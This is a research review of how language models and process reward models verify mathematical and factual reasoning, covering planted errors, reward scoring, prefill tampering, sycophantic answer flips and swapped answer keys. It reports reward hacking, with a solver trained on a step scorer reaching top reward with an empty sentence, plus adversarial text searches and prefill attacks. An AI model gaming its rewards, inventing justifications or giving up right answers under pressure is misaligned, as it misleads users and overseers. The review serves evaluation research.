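In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), a model is instructed to edit a solution by adding exactly one plausible error, such as a wrong sign or an invalid algebraic step, that changes the final answer. In the example, a shopper buys four apples at $2 each and two oranges at $3 each. The edited solution prices the two oranges at $5 instead of $6 and reaches a total of $13 instead of $14.

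In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 solutions in which human annotators had approved every step, and had a model replace one step near the middle with an illogical version, for instance by reversing a comparison or misapplying a rule. They left all the other steps unchanged, including the correct ending.

### What a check of each step has to do

The table shows a correct solution to the equation 3(x − 4) = x + 6 and two altered solutions that contain the same mistake in expanding the bracket.

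| Step | Sound solution | Error carried through | Right answer kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand the bracket | 3x − 12 = x + 6 | 3x − 4 = x + 6 | 3x − 4 = x + 6 |
| Collect the terms | 2x = 18 | 2x = 10 | 2x = 18 |
| Divide by 2 | x = 9 | x = 5 | x = 9 |

A verifier that judges by fluency accepts all three solutions, because each has tidy equations in the usual order. One that checks only the final answer rejects x = 5 but accepts both solutions that end in x = 9. A verifier that checks whether expanding, collecting and dividing are the right operations, but doesn't recompute their results, also accepts all three.

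To catch the error, the verifier has to work out each line from the one before and compare the result with what is written. Multiplying the bracket by 3 gives 3x − 12, so the first line of both altered solutions is wrong. In the solution that keeps the right answer, the second line is wrong too, because 3x − 4 = x + 6 leads to 2x = 10. The verifier then has to reject this solution even though they both reach the answer 9.

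Verifiers make similar mistakes on errors that nobody planted. Naik and colleagues examined flawed olympiad proofs that GPT-OSS-120B had accepted. In one case the model repeated an invalid argument about inequalities and approved it. In another it invented a justification that the proof lacked and didn't report the gap. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that a grader built on OpenAI's o3 sometimes gave high marks to proofs that merely looked complete and treated fatal gaps as minor omissions.

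### How a process reward model scores a solution

Developers train process reward models to judge every step. In the set-up that *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) describes, the solution has a marker after each step, and the model produces one score at each marker, based on the probability it gives to the step being correct. Steps that score above a chosen threshold count as correct. The score for step i depends on the question q and all the steps so far:

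rᵢ = PRM(q, s₁, …, sᵢ)

The meaning of the score depends on the training labels. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, distinguish labels for whether a step is correct from labels for how likely it is to lead to the right answer. Developers often estimate that likelihood by having a solver finish the solution many times from that step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) points out that a wrong step can get a good label because the solver later corrects itself, and a correct step can get a bad one because the solver later fails.

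The system then combines the step scores into one. Suppose a model scores the three lines of the x = 5 solution 0.20, 0.90 and 0.85. The lowest score is 0.20, the average is 0.65 and the last is 0.85, so the system could accept or reject the solution depending on how the scores are combined. Using the last score makes sense if the model estimates the chance of success, since an early error should lower every later score, but this fails if the later scores don't reflect the error.

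Averaging invites padding. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, show that adding m steps to a solution of k steps changes its average score by

m / (k + m) × (average score of the added steps − average score of the original steps)

Adding three harmless restatements that score 0.95 each would raise the mean score of the x = 5 solution from 0.65 to 0.80, but its lowest score would still be 0.20.

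### Three levels of pressure

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested three open process reward models: the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. They used the last step's score for the Skywork models, which estimate the chance of success, and the lowest step score for Qwen, which is designed to find the first error.

At the first level, GPT-4o edited solutions from ProcessBench, a benchmark in which people have marked where the reasoning goes wrong. Some edits changed only the style, while others broke the logic or made the solution no longer match its question.

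| Edit | Average change, Qwen 7B | Average change, Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Swapping in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Changing the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Adding a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Removing the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

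The style edits changed the reward by less than 0.1 for the vast majority of solutions. The other edits had larger but uneven effects. When the researchers added a false assumption, Qwen's score fell sharply for many solutions but barely changed for others. The paper's description of the results for unrelated questions conflicts with its averages. It describes Skywork as reliably penalising the mismatch and Qwen as largely missing it, but the average drop was larger for Qwen.

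Some of the false assumptions may also do little harm. In the paper's example, the added sentence contains the assumption that two numbers are greater than 20 and then continues the calculation. If the later steps never use the assumption, a small drop in the score is reasonable.

The second level was an automatic search, with access to the scorer's internal calculations, for text that raises the score of a wrong solution. The search optimised 100 tokens of added text on eight wrong solutions to AIME 2024 problems. The researchers then added the same text to eight solutions from AIME 2025.

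| Scorer | 2024, before | 2024, after | 2025, before | 2025, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0.237 | 0.954 | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork 7B | 0.287 | 0.346 | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.658 | 0.437 | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The attack worked well only on the smallest model. The text it found for that model consisted mostly of mathematical connecting words and formatting. Tiwari and colleagues attribute Qwen's resistance to its use of the lowest step score, because raising one step's score doesn't help if another stays low. That can't be the whole explanation, since the larger Skywork model uses the last step's score and also held up fairly well. Each set had only eight solutions, so small differences mean little.

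At the third level, the researchers trained a solver, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on AIME 2024 problems with a process reward model as the only reward source. With Skywork 1.5B as the reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With Qwen 7B, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The paper's summary describes the two runs together as having rewards above 0.9 and accuracy below 4%.

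The solver trained against Qwen learned to write one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, much like the solver that Zhao and colleagues trained with an ordinary language model as verifier. The sentence contains no mathematical claim, so there is no wrong step to lower the score.

The solver trained against Skywork wrote elaborate but faulty solutions. To find out how much of its reward came from style, the researchers had its solutions to AIME 2025 problems rephrased without changing the mathematics. The untrained solver's average reward was 0.246, the trained solver's was 0.641, and rephrasing reduced that to 0.472:

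share of the gain due to style = (0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 / 0.395 ≈ 43%

The figure applies to one small scorer. The other 57% doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning, because rephrasing can leave a faulty argument's structure and length largely unchanged. The drop of 0.169 is far larger than the 0.02 drop that rephrasing caused for the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model at the first level. The models differ in size, but the contrast suggests that a scorer's ratings can seem unaffected by style on ordinary solutions and still rise for a style that training has selected.

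### Do these models only detect fluency?

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current process reward models detect fluency and don't verify reasoning. The best evidence is from Skywork 1.5B, since connecting words and a favoured style both raised its scores. The conclusion is too strong for Qwen. Changing the numbers in a question cut Qwen's score by 0.85 on average, even though the solution was just as fluent. A model that responded only to fluency would not have lowered its score.

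The style edits can't show whether a verifier is judging correctness or fluency. The solutions read well both before and after the edits, so a perfect verifier and a pure fluency detector would both give nearly unchanged scores. A better test would include correct solutions that are clumsily written and wrong ones that read well.

Qwen's failure in training has a different cause. An empty opening contains no errors, so the fault lies in rewarding the absence of errors without requiring an answer. Using AIME problems probably made both failures more likely, because a small solver rarely gets one right, and Lyu and colleagues saw solvers exploit a verifier only on hard problems. A comparison run that rewarded correct final answers would show how much accuracy the solver could have gained.

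The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that these scores contain some information about correctness but are unsafe as the only reward. Shihab and colleagues reached a similar result with five process reward models and 4,687 solutions. They planted an error in the middle of about half the solutions, making the answer wrong. The correlation between score and correctness ranged from 0.10 for RLHFlow's model to 0.43 for Qwen's.

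They also found more sensitivity to form than Tiwari and colleagues did. Adding redundant steps raised the score by more than 10% for 47.6% of solutions with Qwen's model, and reordering the steps did so for 30.2% with Skywork's. Tiwari and colleagues had added words and reordered text only within steps. They had also measured the average change in score, which a rise from 0.05 to 0.06 would hardly affect, even though it counts as a rise of more than 10%.

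### Reasoning models as verifiers

Several studies from 2026 found that models that reason at length before a verdict often check the answer instead of recomputing every step. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) used a program to make four altered copies of each of 720 correct solutions to mathematics exam problems. The program chose wrong numbers close to the right ones. Three reasoning models judged each copy three times, under a prompt that told them to concentrate on the reasoning. The table shows how often the majority verdict was to accept.

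| Version | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | R1-distill 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92.9% | 97.8% | 90.1% |
| One number changed mid-solution, answer correct | 93.1% | 98.2% | 91.9% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted, answer correct | 85.1% | 92.1% | 86.7% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18.1% | 34.3% | 70.6% |
| Answer changed wherever it appears | 24.6% | 54.2% | 61.8% |

Changing a number in the middle of the reasoning had no measurable effect. DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 usually rejected a wrong final answer, but they accepted it more often when the same wrong number also appeared throughout the reasoning, even though this added more errors. When wrong answers matched the reasoning in this way, Qwen3.6 accepted 71% of those within 1% of the correct value and 26% of those more than double it.

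The results for numbers changed mid-solution probably exaggerate the weakness. Most solutions were thousands of tokens long, and the researchers didn't check whether later steps used the altered numbers. A judge might reasonably treat a wrong number as a slip if no later step used it. This objection doesn't apply to the wrong answers that were carried through the whole solution.

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, used flaws that are harder to dismiss as slips. They built 1,001 items with valid answers but invalid reasoning by removing an essential step, shuffling the steps, making the argument circular, or deleting from the question a fact that the solution relies on. Nine reasoning models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as noticing the flaw.

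When the final answer was correct, Claude Fable 5 noticed 83.4% of the flaws, the most of any model, while GPT 5 noticed 51.6% and o1 only 25.2%. When the answer was wrong, every model noticed at least 97.4%. People with at least a secondary education noticed 74.5% of the flaws in solutions with correct answers, though on an easier set of grade-school problems. Missing steps were the hardest flaw for the models to notice, and people did little better than chance on them, so some of the gaps may have been small enough to excuse.

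One circular solution simply asserted that 20 trucks was the only number that fitted. GPT 6 Astra credited the solution with an equation it didn't contain and gave it full marks. Naik and colleagues had seen the same kind of repair.

In a further experiment, Sun and colleagues tested whether a correct final answer leads models to accept flawed reasoning. They took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted and raised the final answer by 1 without changing the reasoning. Between 50.5% and 87.3% of the verdicts changed, depending on the model, so the correct answer must have contributed to the original acceptances.

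In these results, reasoning models clearly outperform trained step scorers only when the error makes the answer wrong. The reasoning models Sun and colleagues tested caught nearly all such errors, while the scores from the five process reward models Shihab and colleagues tested were at best moderately correlated with correctness on problems of similar difficulty. The process reward models were also older and much smaller, so the difference may not come from the type of training. Shihab and colleagues also tested a small general-purpose model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its scores had a correlation of 0.34 with correctness, within the range of the trained scorers, though padding and reordering affected it less. When the answer was right but the reasoning flawed, Sun and colleagues found that process reward models failed in much the same way as reasoning models.

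The position of an error can also affect how often a model accepts an answer. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that GPT-4o accepted 48.6% of answers when they were shown with their natural reasoning. The rate fell to 18.4% when false statements came at the start of the reasoning, but only to 39.2% when they came at the end.

Asking a model to look for a faulty step makes it more likely to report an error, even in a sound solution. Mittal and Arike gave GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini complete solutions, some of them altered, and asked which step, if any, didn't follow. The models reported an error in 88% to 94% of the altered solutions but identified the faulty step in only 56% to 68%. They also reported errors in 40% to 55% of the sound solutions.

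When o4-mini instead judged a single step, with only the preceding steps for context, it caught 92.0% of the planted errors and wrongly rejected 10.4% of the sound steps. The typical solution had 13 steps, so if false alarms were independent and equally likely at every step, a verifier that checked all 13 this way would reject 1 − 0.896¹³, or about 76%, of sound solutions.

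## Tampering with the model's own earlier answer

In the strictest form of self-verification, the answer being checked appears in the conversation as the model's own earlier reply. Suppose a user asks how many rolls a baker has left and the model replies 86. An attacker changes the reply to 96, and the user then asks the model to check its previous answer.

Anyone who can edit the transcript can do this, because the model usually has no separate record of what it wrote. Supplying the beginning of a reply that the model then has to continue is called prefilling. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested three places for inserted text:

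| Place | What the attacker writes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Part of the working before the reply | "6 × 24 = 154, and after selling 58…" |
| Start of the reply | The first words of the answer | "The baker has 96 rolls left, because…" |
| Earlier turn | A complete reply in the history | "The baker has 96 rolls left." |

Most commercial models don't let callers prefill a reply, so much of the detailed evidence comes from open ones.

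### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested how much the apparent source of an error matters by putting identical errors in the model's turn and in the user's message. The model could either continue its own turn after the error or reply in a new turn to a user message that contained the question followed by the error. The test used 286 trivial questions (with wrong answers such as 1 + 1 = 3), 1,313 grade-school problems with planted errors, and 448 harder problems with errors that models had really made. A model passed if it still reached the right final answer.

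blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

If a model corrects 80 of 100 errors in the user's turn but only 20 of the same errors in its own, its blind spot is 75%. It could correct at least 60 of those errors but failed to when they appeared in its own turn. Across 14 open models without extended reasoning, the average blind spot was 64.5%. It was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for the older Claude 3.5 Haiku.

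| Model | Questions | Accuracy, user's turn | Accuracy, model's turn | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Trivial | 99.7% | 42.7% | 57.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Grade-school | 97.4% | 65.5% | 32.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Harder | 87.7% | 57.6% | 34.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Trivial | 82.2% | 69.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Grade-school | 88.4% | 32.8% | 62.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Harder | 38.2% | 8.0% | 78.9% |

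The blind spot is the loss in accuracy as a share of the starting accuracy. On the harder problems, both models lost 30 percentage points, but Claude 3.5 Haiku's blind spot is more than twice as large as the other model's because it started from a much lower accuracy. The blind spot is not a false acceptance rate, and it means little without the two accuracies used to calculate it.

The benchmark also includes no prompt asking the model whether the answer is correct. The model has to respond to a wrong answer in a user's message, but after "The answer is 3" in its own turn, it can stop. Part of the blind spot may therefore come from the model stopping without judging the answer at all. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation. A direct test of self-verification would leave the altered answer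 in the model's turn, have the user ask whether it is right, and compare the model's verdict with its verdict when the user quotes the same answer as a colleague's.

Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 4.5% to 79.3%, not far below the 89.4% it reached with reasoning on. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. These results fit the idea that many models were stopping too early, since each word makes the model continue. But every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

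Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In several common sets of example conversations, the median reply contains no word such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. In two sets written by reasoning models, the median replies contain 30 and 170 such words. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these sets reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Most reasoning models had a small or negative blind spot, but a version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs still had one of 49% on the trivial questions.

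In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, internal activity also differed consistently depending on whether the error was in the user's turn or the model's own. When Tsui shifted that activity towards the pattern for a user's error, the models corrected more errors in their own turns, even though the text was unchanged. "Wait" caused almost none of this shift, so it must work mainly in another way.

Tests with planted errors overstate how well models correct their own mistakes. Tsui also collected errors that three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if a user had made them. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors, depending on the model and the source of the problems.

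### Asking a model whether its reply was altered

If a model could recognise inserted text, it might warn the user or discount the answer. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) tested whether ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters could recognise such text. They gave each model 1,085 harmful requests and forced it to begin its reply as though it would comply. Afterwards they asked it either "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" or "Did anyone tamper with your response?"

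Where the inserted opening had changed whether the model refused, the models claimed an average of 25.3% of the altered replies as intended. That doesn't mean they recognised the rest as altered, because a model that disowned every reply would claim none. The researchers therefore also asked about untouched replies:

recognition gap = share of untouched replies claimed − share of altered replies claimed

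Qwen3-14B claimed about 87% of its untouched replies as its own and 13% of the altered ones, the largest gap at 74 points. The models with 3 or 4 billion parameters had little or no gap, and some claimed altered replies more often than untouched ones.

When asked about tampering, Qwen3-14B almost always denied that anyone had tampered with its reply, whether or not someone had, so its gap fell to zero. The 8- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models did the same. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B still distinguished tampered replies from untampered ones to some extent, with gaps of 24 and 27 points. A tester who asked only one of the questions could rank Qwen3-14B as the best of the ten models or as no better than chance, depending on the question.

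Much of what looks like recognition seems to be a reaction to harmful content. When models disowned a reply, they mostly cited their policies, a safety failure or a lack of intent. Nguyen and colleagues edited six models to suppress the internal signal that produces refusals, and the gap shrank to within six points of zero in all of them. Editing the models in random directions also reduced the gap in some of them, so the refusal signal isn't the only cause. When another test used a harmless inserted opening unrelated to the request, the gap vanished in the Qwen models but remained in two Gemma models. A changed number of bread rolls gives a model no reason to refuse, so the main results probably overstate how well the Qwen models would notice an altered sum.

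Training didn't solve the problem. It widened the gap on the question about intention for every trained model with at least 8 billion parameters, but not on the question about tampering. It also made most of the models more likely to go along with a harmful opening.

Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content with everyday preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters, and also tested commercial models. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way in all seven wordings, then inserted text favouring the other option. When asked whether someone else had written any of its earlier text, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were placed, and never flagged an untouched reply. With the most helpful prompting, it identified 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. But warning models about insertions before they replied also led them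 to disown more of their own text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) uses a still more suggestive system prompt, which tells the model there is a 50% chance that researchers wrote its opening and lists signs to look for. Results from such a prompt can't be compared with those from a plain question.

Noticing an insertion and resisting it were largely separate. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.5 did one without the other.

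| Place of the inserted text | Noticed it but followed it | Didn't notice it but returned to its usual preference |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the reply | 28% | 12% |
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

An unfamiliar writing style mainly made models more likely to detect inserted text, while a conflict with their usual preference mainly made them more likely to resist it. Resistance matters more for verification, because a verifier has to reject the wrong answer, 96, and should accept the right one, 86, regardless of who wrote it.

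A denial of authorship is also weak evidence of tampering. On records of coding work, GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim an attempt as their own if it had succeeded, while Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing most of its own successful work. Some of the models' apparent skill at recognizing their own work came from hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added. When the researchers asked models to continue an altered conversation, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever mentioned, unprompted, that earlier words weren't theirs.

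### Errors that a user repeats

Moving an error from the model's turn to the user's doesn't guarantee that the model will check it. In *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025) had five models each write two true and two false statements about each of 1,000 films, then judge which were true. In a later conversation, a user described the false statements as favourite scenes.

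Excluding replies of "I don't know", Gemini 2.5 Flash had judged 94.3% of its own statements correctly, and DeepSeek's reasoning model 91.7%. Yet Gemini agreed with the user about false scenes in 58.7% of cases and DeepSeek's model in 64.6%, often praising the choice of scene. GPT-5 agreed in 13.3% of cases, Grok 4 in 11.2%, and Claude Opus 4 only rarely. Most of the false scenes that models accepted were ones they had earlier judged false.

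Tsui's models corrected users far more readily, but they were given a question and a proposed answer, whereas a user who mentions a favourite scene isn't asking for a check. The film test also has no independent answer key. If a model invented a "false" scene that really is in the film, agreeing with the user was right. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which makes the exact rates uncertain but can hardly explain differences as large as those between DeepSeek and Claude.

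### Challenges to a correct answer

An attacker who can't edit the conversation can still dispute what the model said. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran et al., 2026) measured how often an argument alone makes a model give up a right answer, using 2,052 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Following instructions, each model first wrote arguments for the wrong options. In a new session, it answered the question normally. If it was right, it then read one of those arguments and answered again. The argument was either anonymous or came with a note saying the model had written it in an earlier session.

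| Model | Flip rate, anonymous argument | Flip rate, "produced by you" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% |

The note raised the flip rate of every model, by 7.1 points on average. An attacker can therefore exploit a model's supposed earlier words by adding one sentence, without access to the transcript. The note is true but misleading, since it omits that the model was instructed to write the argument. The study didn't attribute the argument to anyone else, so some of the increase might have come from naming any source at all.

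Longer arguments made a clear difference only for the two smaller Qwen models, whose flip rates rose by about ten points when arguments went from one sentence to ten. Differences between the challenged models explained 76.7% of the variation in flip rates, and differences between the models that wrote the arguments explained 12.0%. An attacker could still raise flip rates by up to 23.6 points by choosing the most effective argument for each question from all the models.

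Several of the seven models that Nikeghbal and colleagues call "frontier" are small, and all seven ran with reasoning switched off. The prompt also introduced each argument as support for another choice "as correct", which is itself a hint. The rates include any answers that would have changed if the researchers had just repeated the question.

Reasoning models held up better in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026), although the questions and the challenges were different. The researchers asked nine models 700 multiple-choice questions and challenged every right answer eight times in a row. Their counts give the share of initially right answers that each model changed at least once:

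| Model | Changed at least once |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6% |
| Grok 3 | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13% |
| Grok 4.1 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% |
| Qwen 3 | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40% |
| Claude 4.5 | 52% |

Many of the changes were temporary. Claude 4.5 later returned to the right answer in about half of the cases where it had changed it. On a score that penalises early changes most, all of the nine models except Claude 4.5 were significantly more consistent than GPT-4o, an older model without extended reasoning. The nine models are also newer, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. The paper suggests that some models recovered from errors during the challenges, because their accuracy was higher in later rounds than at the start. But those rounds included only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so the two figures cover different sets of questions.

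Li and colleagues sort the failures into five modes:

| Failure mode | Challenge before the change | Cases | Cases per kind of challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-doubt | "Are you sure?", or a demand to think again | 338 | 169 |
| Social conformity | A claim of expertise, a claimed majority, or a wrong answer presented as agreed | 337 | 112 |
| Emotional susceptibility | Disappointment or rudeness | 278 | 139 |
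| Suggestion hijacking | A specific wrong answer put forward as the user's view | 155 | 155 |
| Reasoning fatigue | Any; the answer keeps changing | 239 | – |

The paper emphasises that self-doubt and social conformity make up half the cases, but these two modes also cover five of the eight kinds of challenge. Per kind of challenge, social conformity is the least common of the four modes tied to particular messages, and a specific wrong suggestion is nearly as effective as simple doubt. The modes' names imply causes that the sorting doesn't establish, since four of the modes mostly record which message came before the change. For every model, the number of "fatigue" cases equals the number of conversations in which the answer switched back and forth, so this mode describes a pattern without explaining it.

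### Keeping right answers and giving up wrong ones

Both studies challenge only right answers, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. That model would also keep the wrong answer of 96 rolls if an attacker had put it in the model's turn. A test of robust verification needs both right and wrong answers, to check that the model keeps the right ones and gives up the wrong ones.

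In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) collected questions on which two models disagreed and balanced them so that the model under test was initially right about half the time. They then showed it the other answer, either as a user's objection or side by side with its own answer for it to judge. When the model was initially wrong, the other answer was right. The table gives averages for eight models from 2025 or earlier.

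| How the other answer appeared | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 31% | 56% | 25 points |
| Objection with full reasoning | 45% | 66% | 21 points |
| Objection with the answer alone, neutrally worded | 16% | 32% | 15 points |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is…" | 43% | 65% | 22 points |
| "The answer should be…" | 76% | 93% | 17 points |

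The neutrally worded objection led the models to abandon the fewest right answers, but it also led to the fewest corrections of wrong ones and the smallest difference between these two rates. The blunt "The answer should be…" changed most of the right answers and most of the wrong ones. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers kept and the share of wrong answers corrected, was between about 58% and 62% in all five settings. A model that never changed its answer, or always gave in, would score 50%. The wording strongly affected how often the models switched, from 24% to 85% of the time, but had little effect on how well they chose when to switch.

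Side-by-side judging did best, which supports moving a disputed answer out of the conversation before checking it. But it beat an objection with the same full reasoning by less than two points of balanced accuracy, and GPT-4o mini adopted the other answer more often when judging side by side. These low scores come from questions chosen because models disagreed about them, so they don't describe verification in general.

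*Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) tested four models on 200 mathematics and reasoning questions and challenged each answer without suggesting another. The challenge was either "Are you sure?" or, separately, "You are wrong!"

| Model | Challenge | Right answers lost | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | "Are you sure?" | 2 of 169 (1%) | 7 of 31 (23%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | "You are wrong!" | 14 of 169 (8%) | 11 of 31 (35%) |
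| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | "Are you sure?" | 9 of 131 (7%) | 10 of 69 (14%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | "You are wrong!" | 93 of 131 (71%) | 11 of 69 (16%) |
| GPT-5.2 | "Are you sure?" | 72 of 133 (54%) | 6 of 67 (9%) |
| GPT-5.2 | "You are wrong!" | 30 of 133 (23%) | 11 of 67 (16%) |
| Llama 4 Scout | "Are you sure?" | 6 of 73 (8%) | 12 of 127 (9%) |
| Llama 4 Scout | "You are wrong!" | 14 of 73 (19%) | 18 of 127 (14%) |

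Gemini 3 Pro came closest to the ideal. After a flat contradiction, it fixed about a third of its wrong answers and lost only 8% of its right ones. Its accuracy still fell slightly, because it had started with far more right answers than wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost most of its right answers when contradicted, and fixed hardly more errors than it did after a gentle question. In this test, it is easier to lose a right answer than to fix a wrong one, because any change can spoil a right answer but a correction requires finding the solution.

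The benchmark's summary score doesn't show much of this. A model earns one point per question for a right answer before the challenge and another for a right answer after it, so the score is the average of the two accuracies. Under "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 scores 50 out of 100 and Llama 4 Scout scores 38, although GPT-5.2 abandoned more than half of its right answers and Llama kept 92% of its right answers. Llama's score is low because it got few questions right before the challenge.

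The 54% for GPT-5.2 is also hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' results, where the same model changed only 13% of its right answers over eight challenges, one of them "Are you sure?" Saadat and Nemzer used harder questions, on which GPT-5.2 was right 66.5% of the time, compared with 82.3% in Li and colleagues' study, and the reasoning settings may have differed. Saadat and Nemzer also scored replies only as correct or incorrect. If GPT-5.2 sometimes expressed doubt or withdrew an answer without giving another, those replies may have counted as lost answers, but confirming this would require reading them.

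## Tampered reference answers and evidence

A verifier can misjudge an unaltered answer if it checks the answer against false material. In the baker's problem, a verifier that follows a changed answer key will accept 96 and reject 86. For a factual question, an attacker could instead publish a false web page that the verifier might find when it searches.

These attacks call for different behaviour from the verifier. An instruction to grade by the key gives the key the last word. A document found by search is only evidence, and the verifier should weigh it against other documents and its own knowledge. A planted document also matters only if the search retrieves it. (An invented citation inside an answer is different again, because it names a source without supplying one.)

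### Swapping the answer key

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, January 2026) tested how 13 GPT, Llama and Qwen models judge answers when the reference answer contradicts what they learned in training. The newest model was GPT-5, from August 2025. The questions came from two general-knowledge datasets, one of school science (SciQ) and one of facts that may change over time (FreshQA).

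For each question, the researchers made a false reference answer, or key, to go with the original, and wrote one response to match each key. For a question asking how many campuses the University of California has, the original key is 10 and the false key is 126. A judge that follows the key should accept "10" and reject "126" when given the original key, and do the reverse when given the false one.

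The researchers made false keys in two main ways. A random swap took another answer of the same type from the dataset, and a plausible swap used a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5. They discarded any false key that one of the judges believed. Their main measure is the accuracy that a judge loses when the key changes:

lost accuracy = accuracy with the original key − accuracy with the false key

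Accuracy here means the share of verdicts that agree with whichever answer key the judge was given. GPT-4o's accuracy on the science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8% after random swaps.

Such an average combines two different mistakes. The table separates them for seven judges, again for random swaps on the science questions. With the original keys, all seven were between 92.7% and 99.1% accurate.

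| Judge | Accepts the answer that matches the false key | Accepts the true answer | Verdicts that agree with the false key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 8.2% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning version | 92.7% | 76.0% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 18.8% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.3% | 8.8% | 54.7% |
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 14.5% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.3% | 57.9% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 47.1% | 76.9% | 35.1% |

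The two versions of Qwen3-4B have similar overall results for opposite reasons. The ordinary version rejected nearly everything, while the reasoning version usually accepted both answers. It accepted one because it matched the key and the other because it was correct.

Lee and colleagues conclude that judges rely too much on learned knowledge and disregard the key. That describes Qwen2.5-72B well, since it accepted most of the true answers despite the key. But GPT-4o rejected 85.5% of the true answers, which it would have accepted if it had simply replaced the key with its own knowledge. It seems to have accepted an answer only if it matched the key and was believable, and after a swap almost no answer could do both.

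The conclusion is also too broad for GPT-5, which never lost more than 2.8 points on any dataset with either kind of swap.

### When learned knowledge overrides the key

Further results link the lost accuracy to a judge's prior knowledge. Judges departed from the key more often when the false key named a famous person than when it named an obscure one. They also lost less accuracy on fast-changing facts, where their prior knowledge was probably weaker, than on facts that never change.

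In another test, the researchers used only questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original key, and made the judge's answer the new key. The loss almost disappeared, which shows that a judge can apply a swapped key that matches its own answer. But the judges applied the original keys about as well, even though those keys contradicted their answers, so disagreement alone doesn't make a judge abandon the key. The judges mostly got these questions wrong, so they may have had little confidence in their answers.

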